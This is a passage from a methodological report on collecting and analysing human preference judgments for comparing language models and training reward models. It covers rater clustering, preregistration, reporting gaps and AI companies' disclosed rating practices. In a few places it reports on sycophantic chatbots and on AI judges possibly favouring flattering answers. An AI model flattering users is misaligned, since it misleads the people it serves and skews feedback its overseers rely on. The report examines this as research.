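| 200 | 100 | 3,361 | 52.4% |
| 320 | 62 or 63 | 4,908 | 52.0% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 10,256 | 51.4% |

About 320 raters would therefore be enough to detect a 52% win rate. With fewer than about 245, no number of comparisons would suffice.

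These results depend heavily on ρ, which the developer should estimate from a pilot or an earlier project. If ρ were 0.01, the original 20,000 comparisons would be worth about 4,000 independent comparisons. In the earlier example where half the raters wanted actionable answers and half wanted emotional support, ρ is about 0.25, and the same 20,000 would be worth fewer than 200.

The design effect matters when the developer wants to generalize beyond these raters, whether to users or to the next people it hires. If the developer only wants to know what these 50 people prefer, the differences between them are part of what it is measuring, and the 20,000 comparisons count almost in full. They can support the claim that "our panel preferred model A", but not that people in general do. A claim about people in general requires a representative sample, even with the correction.

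More raters also cost more to recruit and train. Survey statisticians have a formula for the cheapest balance:

best m = √[(cost per rater / cost per comparison) × (1 − ρ) / ρ]

If recruiting and training a rater costs $500 and each comparison costs $5, the best number of comparisons per rater, m, is about 44. A developer may still want more, because 20 repeated comparisons to check consistency would take up nearly half of those.

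### Evidence that the number of raters matters

Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, tested what happens when researchers ignore these differences between raters. They asked 60 crowdworkers per task to rate summaries for coherence or repetition, then used the ratings to simulate new studies in which every summarization system was equally good on average. Each simulated study had 100 documents and three judgments per summary, but the total number of raters varied.

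A test at the 5% level should find a false difference in 5% of such studies. When three raters judged everything, the standard tests found a false difference in about 40% of them. With 60 raters, the rate was still about 8%. Steen and Markert recommend a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much raters and documents vary along with the difference between systems. A simpler option is to average the judgments within independent groups. In the hypothetical project, the developer could calculate each rater's share of wins for A and run the test on those 50 shares.

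The correct analysis prevents false winners but cannot make up for having too few raters. In further simulations, Steen and Markert found that statistical power dropped sharply when there were only a few raters, even though the number of judgments stayed the same.

Their raters scored summaries from 1 to 7 instead of comparing them. Comparisons cancel out a rater's harshness but not a rater's preference for one system's style, and the simulations included both. The problem should therefore also affect comparisons, though perhaps to a different degree.

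*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in ratings of toxic comments. The study used simulations to compare a model that matched human ratings with a slightly worse one. When the simulation treated each comment's raters as unrelated to those of other comments, 500 ratings were enough to detect the difference in accuracy. When it accounted for the same people rating a whole batch, 2,500 ratings were needed.

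Researchers often ignore this problem when planning their studies. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), which used AI judges, assumed independent observations in its power calculations even though its analysis involved repeated measures. The paper acknowledges this and calls the results approximate benchmarks.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found almost no effect of clustering in the Arena data, but it checked only for clustering by prompt, not for correlation between repeated votes by the same person. Nearly every prompt appeared just once for each pair of models, so there was hardly any clustering by prompt to find. The paper's appendix shows that if all the judgments came from a single cluster, a within-cluster correlation (ρ) of just 0.001 would make it impossible to detect a 55% win rate with 90% power.

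### One rater per pair or several

With a budget for 20,000 judgments, the developer can have raters judge 20,000 pairs once each or 4,000 pairs five times each. For estimating a win rate, Steen and Markert found that one judgment per item gave more power and more reliable results. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) likewise found that rankings were more stable when raters judged each document once than when they judged half as many documents twice.

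The variance of the win rate explains why:

variance = (rater variance / number of raters) + (pair variance / number of pairs) + (remaining variance / number of comparisons)

For a fixed number of comparisons, collecting five labels per pair instead of one cuts the number of pairs to a fifth, which increases the middle term without shrinking any other. How much this matters depends on the number of raters. If stable differences between pairs account for 30% of the variation, the change raises the margin of error only from 3.2 to 3.3 points with 50 raters, because differences between raters account for most of the error. With 320 raters, it raises the margin from 1.4 to 1.6 points.

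A developer who only wants to know which model wins more often should usually collect one label per pair. Measuring how people split on an item takes many raters. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 responses per item could make results more reproducible on the same budget, but that study, like the one by Pandita and colleagues, compares models by how closely their outputs match human responses to each item. In the toxicity data, Pandita and colleagues found that one rating per comment was best for measuring accuracy against the most common label, while some measures of the full spread of opinion needed 10 to 40.

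### Using simulation instead of a formula

Simulation can handle cases where formulas become awkward, such as when raters do unequal amounts of work or a study ranks many models. For the hypothetical project, the developer would simulate 50 raters, each with their own rate of picking A, drawn from a distribution with a mean of about 52% and a standard deviation of 11 points. The software would generate 400 choices per rater, run the planned test and record whether the result was significant. The share of significant results over several thousand repetitions estimates the power.

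In *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used simulation to plan a listening study of 24 systems that turn piano recordings into sheet music. In each of 30 trials, a participant would hear an original recording and two computer renderings, then choose the closer match. They counted a simulated study as successful if its ranking of the systems was stable, including the top five. The success rate was 87% with 60 participants and 92% with 80. They aimed for 100 to allow for dropouts and poor responses, and finished with 106 participants and 3,180 judgments.

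They call this success rate "power", although it measures how reliably a study recovers a ranking rather than how often it detects a difference between two systems. The same 3,180 judgments covered 276 pairs of systems, or about 12 per pair, which is far too few to show directly which of two closely matched systems is better.

### How much data a reward model needs

Conventional power analysis calculates how likely a study is to detect one difference of a given size. A reward model's accuracy depends on the variety of prompts, the noise in the labels and the learning method, and no single effect size (δ) can represent all of these factors. The number of pairs is also a poor guide to accuracy, since adding 12 million uncurated pairs barely improved the reward model in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025).

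A learning curve is more useful. The developer trains the reward model on 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 comparisons, then measures each version's accuracy on pairs it did not train on. If accuracy is still rising at 20,000, more data of the same kind will probably help. Different raters should label the test pairs, because otherwise the curve may partly show how well the model has learned the habits of these 50 people.

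The choice between more pairs and more labels per pair is less clear for a reward model than for a win rate. If each rater picks the better answer 75% of the time, single labels are wrong for 25% of pairs, and a majority of five is wrong for about 10%. But with a total of 20,000 labels, collecting five per pair leaves only 4,000 pairs instead of 20,000. Averaging the labels for each pair makes the result more reliable, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts, but a reward model can also average out random errors across similar pairs. Adding new pairs lets it do this and exposes it to more kinds of requests.

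Repeat labels become more valuable as noise increases. In *Quantity vs Quality* (Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller, 2022), a program learned to recognize handwritten digits from labels with artificial errors. The noisier the labels, the more it gained from relabeling old examples instead of adding new ones. However, digits have correct answers, and a reward model may respond differently to labels that reflect genuine disagreement between raters.

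Several labels per pair also make sense when new pairs are expensive, such as when specialists have to write the prompts. They are also useful when the developer wants the model to learn how opinion divides, in which case the developer should keep all five choices instead of a majority label. The test set should have extra labels too, because noisy test labels make a good reward model look worse than it is.

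The developer does not have to collect the same number of labels for every pair. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) describes a method that stops labeling an image once the label seems certain enough. In simulations, this allowed as many as 50% more images to be labeled on the same budget. With preferences, much of the budget could go to pairs on which people reasonably disagree, so the method needs a cap on labels per pair.

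Developers can also save by choosing which pairs to label. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that training worked better when the developer picked pairs with similar predicted scores and spent more of the budget in early rounds. But a program labeled the pairs in these experiments, and the study did not account for some pairs being harder to judge. Human raters are less reliable on close pairs, so the benefit could be smaller with them.

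Choosing close pairs would also distort the win rate, because such pairs are not typical of the answers the models produce. The hypothetical project could recruit 320 raters and split each rater's comparisons between the two purposes. Half of the 20,000 comparisons would use randomly chosen prompts and answers, and only these would count toward the win rate. With about 31 random comparisons per rater, the developer could still detect a win rate as low as 52.2%, compared with 52.0% if all 20,000 were random. The developer could use the other 10,000 for whichever pairs and repeat labels help the reward model most.

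## Fixing the analysis in advance and reporting the method

The sample sizes in the previous section assume that the developer runs one test, chosen before seeing the data. A developer with 20,000 comparisons could run many tests. It could drop raters who seem careless, look only at coding prompts, or pay for another week of data because the result is nearly significant. Any of these choices can be reasonable, but the 5% error rate no longer holds if the developer makes them after seeing which ones put model A ahead.

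### How flexible analysis produces false winners

Suppose models A and B are equally good, and the developer tests coding, health, travel and writing prompts separately. Each test has a 5% chance of finding a difference that does not exist. If the tests are independent and k is the number of tests:

P(at least one false difference) = 1 − 0.95^k

Testing four topics separately gives a 19% chance of finding at least one false difference between A and B. Splitting each topic into short and long prompts makes eight tests and raises the chance to 34%. Half of these false differences favor B, so a developer who would publicize only a win for A has a 10% chance of finding a false one with four tests and 18% with eight, compared with 2.5% for a single test.

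Different analyses of the same comparisons overlap, so the formula exaggerates their combined effect. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, allowed for this by simulating random data with no real effect, starting from 20 observations per group, and counting how often at least one analysis was significant at the 5% level.

| Choice made after seeing the data | False-positive rate |
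|---|---|
| Test two related outcomes and their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender or not | 11.7% |
| Drop one of three conditions or keep them all | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

They also used this kind of flexibility in a real experiment with 20 students. According to their birth dates, students who listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than those who heard a different song (p = 0.040).

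Stopping early can also produce a false winner. If the developer tests the result after every 4,000 comparisons and stops as soon as it is significant, the false-positive rate is about 14%, assuming independent comparisons. Checks planned in advance with a stricter threshold, like those described earlier for translation systems, avoid this problem.

The treatment of ties mostly affects the headline figure. In the earlier example with 4,000 ties, A's share was 55% without the ties and 54% with each counted as half a win. The developer could also report that A won 44% of comparisons outright, or that it "won or tied" 64% of them. All four figures are correct, so the developer should choose one before knowing the result.

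Exclusions leave even more room for judgment. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (Thomson, Reiter and Belz, 2024) describes cases from natural language processing (NLP). One team had four people score each text and discarded any score more than one median absolute deviation, a measure of typical spread, from the median. The standard cutoff is three. For example, the team's rule would reduce scores of 1, 1, 2 and 0 to two scores of 1, turning disagreement into perfect agreement. Another team excluded people whose answers seemed too far from what the researchers expected, but kept no record of what counted as too far.

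### Where preregistration fits

A preregistration commits the developer to these choices before the results can influence them. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) proposed preregistration for language processing in *Preregistering NLP research*, and found only four papers in the field's main archive that mentioned it. Under their proposal, researchers can depart from the plan if they report what they changed and why, and can explore the data freely if they label the results as exploratory. For projects too open-ended to plan in full, van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest preregistering just the human evaluation of the model's output.

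Researchers can keep a preregistration private until the study ends, which might appeal to a company with an unreleased model. But a company could then file several plans and publish only the one that worked. Van Miltenburg and colleagues acknowledge that preregistration cannot prevent deliberate fraud.

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents the arguments for and against preregistration as a dialogue. One objection is that most NLP papers reuse existing datasets, so researchers may already know what the data show when they write the plan. This is less of a problem for preference studies, which usually collect new comparisons, although a developer could still write the predictions after seeing the first week's results. Pilot data should therefore stay out of the main analysis.

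Preregistration is most needed for claims that answer narrow questions, such as whether raters prefer model A or whether new guidelines improve agreement. It could also steer researchers toward safe, narrow hypotheses, which would be a real drawback in open-ended research but not for developers whose questions are already narrow.

Routine production of training data, by contrast, usually has no hypothesis to test, and its guidelines should change when raters find gaps in them. A dated protocol and a change log are therefore more useful. For each change, the log should give the date, the reason, the first comparison affected, and whether the people who made the change had seen how each model was doing. If the developer adds the rule on hedging in week three, an analyst can separate the choices made before it from those made after. Hiding the models' names from staff who decide on exclusions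 is another easy safeguard.

### A short protocol for the hypothetical project

Researchers who register a study on the website AsPredicted answer eight questions. The table adapts them to the claim that raters prefer model A. The exclusion cutoffs are examples, and a pilot could help set the actual ones.

| Question | Plan |
|---|---|
| Existing data | A pilot only, which the main analysis leaves out. |
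| Hypothesis | Raters recruited in this way prefer one model's answers to the other's on a random sample of user prompts. |
| Outcome | Each rater's share of wins for A, counting a tie as half a win. |
| Conditions | Every rater compares A with B. Software allocates prompts at random, hides the models' names and puts A first in exactly half of each rater's comparisons. |
| Main analysis | A two-sided t-test at the 5% level of whether the average of the 50 shares differs from 50%. |
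| Exclusions | Replace any rater who gets fewer than 8 of 10 known-answer items right and also takes less than a third of the usual time on a shared set of pairs. Report the result with and without these raters' work. |
| Sample size | 50 raters with 400 comparisons each, and no tests before the end. |
| Other | One test for each of the four topics, at the 1.25% level. Label all further analyses exploratory. |

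The stricter level for the topics keeps the chance of finding any false difference among them at about 5%. If A wins 52% of comparisons and the intraclass correlation is 0.05, as assumed earlier, the margin of error is about 3 points, so under the protocol the developer should report that the study did not settle the question. The developer could mention that A did well on travel prompts, but only as an idea to test with new data.

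### Preregistered studies of model answers

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) measures whether chatbots support users' control over their own lives, for instance by asking clarifying questions or leaving important decisions to the user. OpenAI's o3 scores each response by deducting points for listed faults. To see whether people would give similar scores, the researchers preregistered a study on AsPredicted in which 468 crowdworkers judged 900 responses. Each response received an average of 5.2 assessments, and each worker contributed about ten on average. The study included attention checks and manipulation checks, and the workers explained the problems they found.

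Krippendorff's alpha was 0.583 between o3 and the average human score, compared with 0.320 between a typical worker and the average of the other workers. Sturgeon and colleagues take this as support for the AI judge. The result suggests that o3 could replace a single crowdworker, but it does not show that o3 could replace a panel, because an average of five people is much less noisy than one person. When the researchers inspected disagreements themselves, they tended to side with the AI judge. This would be stronger evidence if they did not know which score came from the model.

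Sturgeon and colleagues preregistered the human study but developed the benchmark by trial and error. They dropped two of eight planned behaviors, and they rewrote one set of test questions after models in early trials consistently declined to make the user's decision. Preregistering only the human study seems sensible. The workers scored single responses, however, so a preference study would need a different outcome measure and analysis.

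*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports five preregistered studies, one of which is a closer match to a preference study. In it, 500 people had short conversations with three unlabeled chatbots (sycophantic, neutral and challenging) in random order, then chose the one they would most want to keep talking to. They chose the sycophantic chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

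Another of the five studies shows why the label "exploratory" matters. As mentioned earlier, it found that users of a sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with human conversation (5.51 on a seven-point scale, versus 5.70 for users of a neutral one). The researchers preregistered satisfaction as an exploratory measure and describe it that way in the body of the paper. The abstract omits the label, so someone who reads only the abstract could give the finding too much weight.

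A sample size planned in advance can still be too small. For their experiment with live conversations, Cheng and colleagues aimed for 800 people to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. By the usual formula, two groups of 400 have only about a 29% chance of detecting an effect that small, and an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.2. Stating the target at least lets readers check whether the sample is large enough.

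### What published papers leave out

Readers can check only what researchers report. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,667 labeling tasks in 1,603 papers from major NLP conferences and a journal between 2018 and 2025. The table shows how often the papers reported some details of the labeling.

| Detail | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited raters | 90.4% |
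| Raters' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items labeled | 86.0% |
| Released guidelines | 34.1% |
| Raters' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Rater training | 18.7% |

Papers usually report where the raters came from and how much they labeled, but give much less detail about how they learned the task. Studies that used human judgments to evaluate models reported less than studies that built datasets, and the gap persisted throughout the period. This is worrying because claims that one model is better than another often depend on such evaluations.

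In 2022, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) introduced a checklist of questions for authors about their data and raters. The audit found no clear jump in reporting afterward. Reporting improved steadily from 2018 to 2021 and more slowly after that. The growing share of evaluation studies does not explain the slowdown, because improvement slowed in both types of study at about the same time. A similar checklist from the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021 may have changed reporting habits before the ACL introduced its own. The audit had no comparison group, so it cannot show what would have happened without the ACL's checklist.

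An AI model extracted these details from the papers. It matched the human experts' agreed labels 79.9% of the time, about as often as two experts matched each other (79.2%). Human agreement was lower for some items, including recruitment and guidelines, so small differences in the table mean little, but the gap between 90% and 19% is too large to dismiss. The rates may be somewhat optimistic because Kunilovskaya and colleagues searched for papers that mention human labeling in the title or abstract.

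The audit covers academic papers, so it does not measure how companies document their own preference data. It also misses any practice that a paper did not report. Some teams surely trained their raters without mentioning it, so 18.7% is only the share that reported training.

### Why earlier evaluations could not be repeated

Missing details make a study hard to repeat. In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) set out to repeat human evaluations from NLP papers. They excluded evaluations that would cost more than $2,000 or need specialists such as doctors, which left 116 papers. Fewer than 5% of these gave enough public information to repeat the work. The number of participants was unclear in 59 papers, and the type of participant in 37.

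The researchers then wrote to the teams behind all 116 papers and received replies for 39%. Many who replied could not help, most often because they had left the university and nobody had kept the files. Some authors at companies could not share details for business reasons. In the end, only 13% of the papers had complete enough information.

From these, Belz and colleagues selected six experiments and initially found flaws in five. In one, the researchers had randomized the order of items incorrectly. In another, they had excluded some participants from further work for failing improvised attention checks, but kept the answers they had already given. By the time of the later paper on common flaws, the team had found problems in all six. Anyone repeating one of the studies from its published script would have shown raters one system's output twice and left out another system. The researchers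 said they had introduced this mistake while documenting their code after the experiment. Six experiments are too few to estimate how common such errors are, but these researchers had been willing to share their files, and there is no reason to expect fewer errors from those who were not.

Even when other researchers managed to repeat an evaluation, the results often changed. In *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) reviewed earlier reproductions and found none that preserved the original ranking of systems on every quality measured. Several of these studies had only three to seven raters, so chance could have reordered similar systems. A changed ranking means the first result was less certain than it looked, but it does not prove that the original researchers did anything wrong.

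*ReproHum #0927-03* (2024) investigated what might explain the results of one fluency evaluation. It collected ratings from a broader group, from the same people at different times, and with a different definition of fluency. Its findings suggested that the original study had collected too few ratings and that its question may have been ambiguous.

Most of the missing information is easy to save during a project and hard to recover years later. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend reporting recruitment, expertise, language proficiency, training, pay, quality control, the guidelines, and the numbers of raters and items for every labeling task. They call for similar standards when an AI model does the judging, including its exact version, prompt and settings. A preference dataset should also record:

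- an anonymous rater ID, a timestamp and the position of each answer for every comparison
- which model wrote each answer
- ties, skipped pairs and repeated comparisons
- every exclusion, with the rule that led to it
- the version of the guidelines in force at the time

Even a detailed checklist leaves room for vague answers. Belz and colleagues found that authors could feel they had described everything when others still could not tell what they had done. They suggest having someone outside the project fill in the form and seeing where that person gets stuck.

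## What AI companies have disclosed about their practice

Academic papers often leave out how raters learned their task, and AI companies have become less open about it over time. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, examined public documents on six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Most of the detail about raters came from reports published in 2022 and 2023. Two of the fullest reports, from OpenAI and Anthropic, concern models much weaker than today's, so they are better evidence of the companies' early practices than of what they do now.

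### OpenAI's procedure for InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers, wrote replies to delicate prompts and said which topics or cultural groups they could identify sensitive speech for. The researchers set soft cutoffs of 75% agreement with their own labels on the first two tasks and a score of 6 out of 7 on the third, and made the final choice subjectively.

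To collect comparisons faster, OpenAI had each rater rank between four and nine answers to a prompt. Ranking K answers produces K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so one task yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. Comparisons from the same task are not independent, because a rater who misreads one of nine answers can get eight pairs wrong. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfit, meaning that it learned patterns in its training examples that did not carry over to new ones. Processing all the pairs from a prompt together prevented this. The raters still gave less independent information than the number of pairs suggests.

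Ouyang and colleagues also told raters to put helpfulness first when labeling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A model could therefore learn what the training raters rewarded and still score badly. They said they had left some difficult design decisions, such as when a model should refuse a request, for later work. They suspected that the model hedged too much partly because they had told raters to reward "epistemic humility". They could have tested this by giving that instruction to a random half of the raters.

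OpenAI checked whether its results depended on particular raters. A second group, which had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test, preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original raters. OpenAI also split the original raters into five groups, trained reward models on data from four groups at a time, and used them to predict the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for raters whose choices were in the training data. The reward models had evidently learned more than the habits of individual raters, although all the raters came from the same vendors and worked for the same company.

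### Anthropic's lighter screening

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes a looser process. Anthropic invited US workers with a "Masters" qualification on Amazon's crowdwork site, Mechanical Turk, then looked closely at the roughly 20 people who had supplied about 80% of the data. It decided whom to keep by reading their conversations with the model, because it expected people who wrote well to judge answers well too. It later hired others through Upwork in a similar way, which gave it a regular group of about 30.

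Raters wrote their own messages and chose between two answers at each turn of the conversation. In the helpfulness task, they picked the better answer. In another task, they tried to draw out harmful answers and picked the more harmful one. The two tasks produced about 162,000 comparisons.

Anthropic did not select raters by their agreement with its researchers. Bai and colleagues report that when raters reviewed one another's conversations in a trial, people who discussed difficult topics often got lower agreement scores because the choices were harder. Selecting for agreement would have penalized them. This is a good argument against using agreement to judge raters who choose their own topics, but a weaker one against known-answer items, because a developer could give everyone the same few clear-cut pairs as a separate task.

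Anthropic's detailed guidelines asked raters to check facts and to distrust web links, because the model had no internet access and often made up links. Raters still often preferred answers with links that did not work. The researchers had not expected raters to do much fact-checking. A comprehension question could have shown whether raters had missed the warning about links or had understood it and ignored it.

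Anthropic recorded some preferences from edits rather than from choices between two answers. Its Upwork raters could edit an answer, and the edited version was then stored as the winner, "assuming the edit was better". This affected less than 10% of the data from the project's last phase. Showing both versions to another rater, without saying which was the edit, would have tested the assumption.

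The group of raters also changed while Anthropic was updating its models about once a week. Bai and colleagues warn that rater quality probably improved over the project, which makes it harder to compare early and late models. They ran another experiment with the amount of data and the training settings held fixed. Having the same raters judge early and late models in a random order would control more directly for changes in the raters.

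### Which standards the two papers report

The table compares the two procedures with the standards from earlier sections. "Not stated" means the researchers do not mention the practice where they describe their data collection, though the company may still have followed it.

| Practice | OpenAI (Ouyang and colleagues) | Anthropic (Bai and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order of answers | Not stated | Not stated |
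| Same pair shown in both orders | Not stated | Not stated |
| Known-answer items | Reported, for screening | Reported absent as a routine check |
| Comprehension test on the instructions | Not stated | Not stated |
| Several labels per pair | Reported absent for most pairs | Reported, for a trial and a later check |
| Repeats by the same rater | Not stated | Not stated |
| Sample size justified in advance | Not stated | Not stated |
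| Preregistration | Not stated | Not stated |
| Rater demographics | Reported, from 19 people | Reported, from an anonymous survey |

The demographic figures are less reliable than they look. Only 19 of OpenAI's 40 or so contractors answered its survey, so each respondent counts for about five percentage points. Three-quarters of the respondents were under 35, and most came from Southeast Asia or the United States. Anthropic's raters all lived in the United States and, according to Chalkidis, 68% were White.

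Neither company's paper describes calculating a sample size beforehand, but Anthropic published learning curves. The accuracy of its reward models rose roughly with the logarithm of dataset size, so each doubling of the data brought a similar gain.

### How often raters agreed

OpenAI published agreement rates before InstructGPT. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI researchers gave Scale AI written instructions and about 100 example comparisons, then checked how often their own judgments matched those of Scale AI's raters. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports agreement on which of two summaries was better.

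| Project | Whose judgments | Agreement | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2019, sentiment | Researchers and raters | 38% | 25% |
| OpenAI 2019, summaries | Researchers and raters | 46% | 25% |
| OpenAI 2020, summaries | Researchers and raters | 73% | 50% |
| OpenAI 2022, screened raters | Raters with one another | 72.6% | Not stated |
| OpenAI 2022, unscreened raters | Raters with one another | 77.3% | Not stated |
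| Anthropic 2022, conversations | Researchers and raters | About 63% | 50% |

The raw percentages are not comparable. Correcting for chance with the kappa formula gives 0.28 for OpenAI's 46%, 0.26 for Anthropic's 63%, and 0.46 for the 2020 project's 73%. Anthropic's figure comes from only about 320 comparisons, and Bai and colleagues suspected that this sample was unrepresentative because their reward model also did worse on it than on the rest of the test data.

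OpenAI's unscreened raters agreed with one another more often than its screened raters did, so the result does not support the idea that the screening test made raters more consistent. However, the test was mainly meant to find people who recognized sensitive content, and the two groups may have judged different prompts, so the result does not show that the screening was useless.

The 2020 project also tested whether extra labels help. Taking the majority of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the raters had disagreed with the researchers independently of one another, agreement should have reached 81%. The shortfall suggests that raters tended to disagree with the researchers on the same pairs.

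The researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. Agreement rose to about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons first. A company can evidently produce high agreement through discussion, though this may or may not suit the raters' role.

### What companies have disclosed since 2023

Meta's early reports describe a much larger operation. For *Llama 2* (2023), raters wrote a prompt, chose between two answers and marked the strength of their preference on a four-level scale. Chalkidis puts the total at about 1.4 million comparisons. Meta trained its reward model to leave a larger gap between the two answers' scores when raters strongly preferred one, whereas Anthropic discarded the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally.

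Meta also tested candidates' grammar, reading comprehension, writing and agreement with its standards for judging answers. Chalkidis notes that Meta's report describes these tests in relation to people who wrote example answers, so it is unclear whether the people who compared answers took them too. The report gives neither the raters' demographics nor their number, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 1.4 million comparisons came from 50 people or 5,000.

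*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta collected new preferences in each of six rounds of training. Each pair of answers came from two different models, which makes it especially important to randomize their positions. Raters could improve the answer they preferred, and Meta ranked the edited version above the original, much as Anthropic had done. Meta also reviewed the data and gave raters feedback. Feedback during collection can correct misunderstandings early, but it can also change raters' standards between rounds.

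After these reports, the published detail thins out. Chalkidis found the following in later documents and in those from companies that had disclosed little to begin with:

- **OpenAI:** the documents for GPT-4 and later models add nothing on how the company hired or trained raters.
- **Anthropic:** the documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 say that outside platforms hire and manage people who choose between answers, but Chalkidis found no figures for how much data they supplied.
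- **Google:** the first Gemini report says that the company considered diversity of gender, age and ethnicity for "certain" data projects, without saying whether these included preference data.
- **Meta:** the Llama 4 model card mentions human data from vendors only in general terms.
- **Alibaba:** the reports on its Qwen models list criteria such as truthfulness and conciseness but do not describe the raters.

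The newest documents in the survey are for GPT-5, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, Llama 4 and comparable models from 2025, so it does not include the companies' disclosures about their 2026 models. None of its ten questions covered answer order, repeated comparisons or preregistration.

Outsiders can examine a company's practice more closely when it publishes its preference data. Of the model families Chalkidis surveyed, only Anthropic's Claude came with such data. NVIDIA, which was not in the survey, has released datasets in which several raters judged each pair. Its researchers reported the slight lean, described earlier, toward the second answer.

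One of the more detailed recent accounts comes from RedNote, a Chinese social media platform. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company used experts to calibrate the AI judges that train its search assistant. One group of experts scored answers without seeing the AI judge's reasoning, and another group saw the reasoning and its citations. This was meant to limit anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a judgment one has already seen. When the two groups disagreed, senior experts decided.

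This is an experimental control, and an earlier study in which false notes about majority opinion swayed raters suggests that it is needed. The first group judges an answer as a user would, while the second can more easily spot a false claim that sounds plausible. The difference between the groups would measure anchoring alone only if the platform assigned experts to them at random and gave both the same citations.

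### Project Lily

A company can rely heavily on human raters without describing them in its technical reports. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, a 404 Media investigation, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read and rate real ChatGPT conversations. The article draws on leaked instruction guides, Slack channels, user prompts and the rating system. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models.

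A contractor reads a real user's prompt, which can include a whole conversation, summarizes what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques several answers. According to one guide, answers should show an understanding of the user's intent, be helpful and accurate, and have a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Other documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and not to present itself as human.

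Several parts of this procedure match the standards in earlier sections. The prompts come from actual users, and the guide tells contractors which qualities to look for. The summary could serve as a comprehension check on every item, if someone reads it. The critique can show why a contractor preferred an answer. Both steps might also influence the rating, since a contractor who has committed to one reading of an ambiguous request may mark down answers that follow another.

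The dashboard lets contractors choose their own tasks, so tasks are not assigned at random. Contractors' tastes could therefore be confounded with the type of question, as in the earlier example of NVIDIA's two vendors.

Contractors do not see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of the user's past requests to ChatGPT and, in some cases, where the user may live. This can help them judge whether an answer suits the user, but it could also lead them to rate the same answer differently depending on who they think asked. OpenAI could test for this bias by hiding the summary from a random half of contractors.

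The summaries and prompts also raise a privacy problem. Some users had asked ChatGPT to keep their conversations private. OpenAI says it filters out personal information before contractors see a prompt, but acknowledges that some gets through. Under the guide, contractors are to escalate prompts that contain personal information or raise safety concerns. If escalation removes those prompts from the ordinary rating process, the remaining prompts will underrepresent sensitive conversations.

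Cox does not make clear how the software orders the answers, how many contractors rate each one, or whether anyone sees the same answers twice. It is also unclear how OpenAI combines accuracy, style and warmth into a rating, or how much the ratings count in training. Contractors have reportedly used AI to do this kind of work, which makes checks on rater quality particularly relevant, but the leaked guidance on spotting AI use does not show how well those checks work.

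### Replacing raters with AI judges

Companies can pay people for fewer comparisons by having a language model make them instead. According to Chalkidis, Meta acknowledges in its Llama 3 report that models generated most of the data used in the model's later training, and Alibaba describes a similar shift in its reports. Anthropic gave its models a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution, and used AI feedback based on it. The list makes the intended values explicit instead of leaving them to be inferred from thousands of human choices.

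AI judges need a clear question much as human raters do. *Skywork-Reward-V2* gave its AI judges nearly the same guidelines as its human raters, along with up to eight labeled examples. It removed the sentences about web searches from the guidelines for judges that could not browse, so those judges had the same criteria for accuracy as the human raters but fewer ways to check it.

Counterbalancing and known-answer items also apply when a model does the judging, and the report gives the exact model version and prompt instead of the rater's background. Pay and recruitment then matter only for the people whose choices the developer uses to test the model judge.

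Independent judgments are harder to obtain. In *TaP* (2025), human raters agreed with each other on nearly 80% of 300 sampled pairs, while AI judges agreed with each other on more than 90%. Agreement between humans and AI judges was around 80% and reached 90% in the best case. The paper concludes that the AI labels reliably reflect human preferences. They may do so on average, but the high agreement among AI judges could also come from a shared bias toward longer or more flattering answers.

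In the hypothetical project, 20,000 verdicts from one AI judge would be like 20,000 comparisons from one human rater. The margin of error would show how precisely the developer had estimated that judge's preferences, but it would not measure how far they differ from users' preferences. Adding a second judge from the same family of models might help very little.

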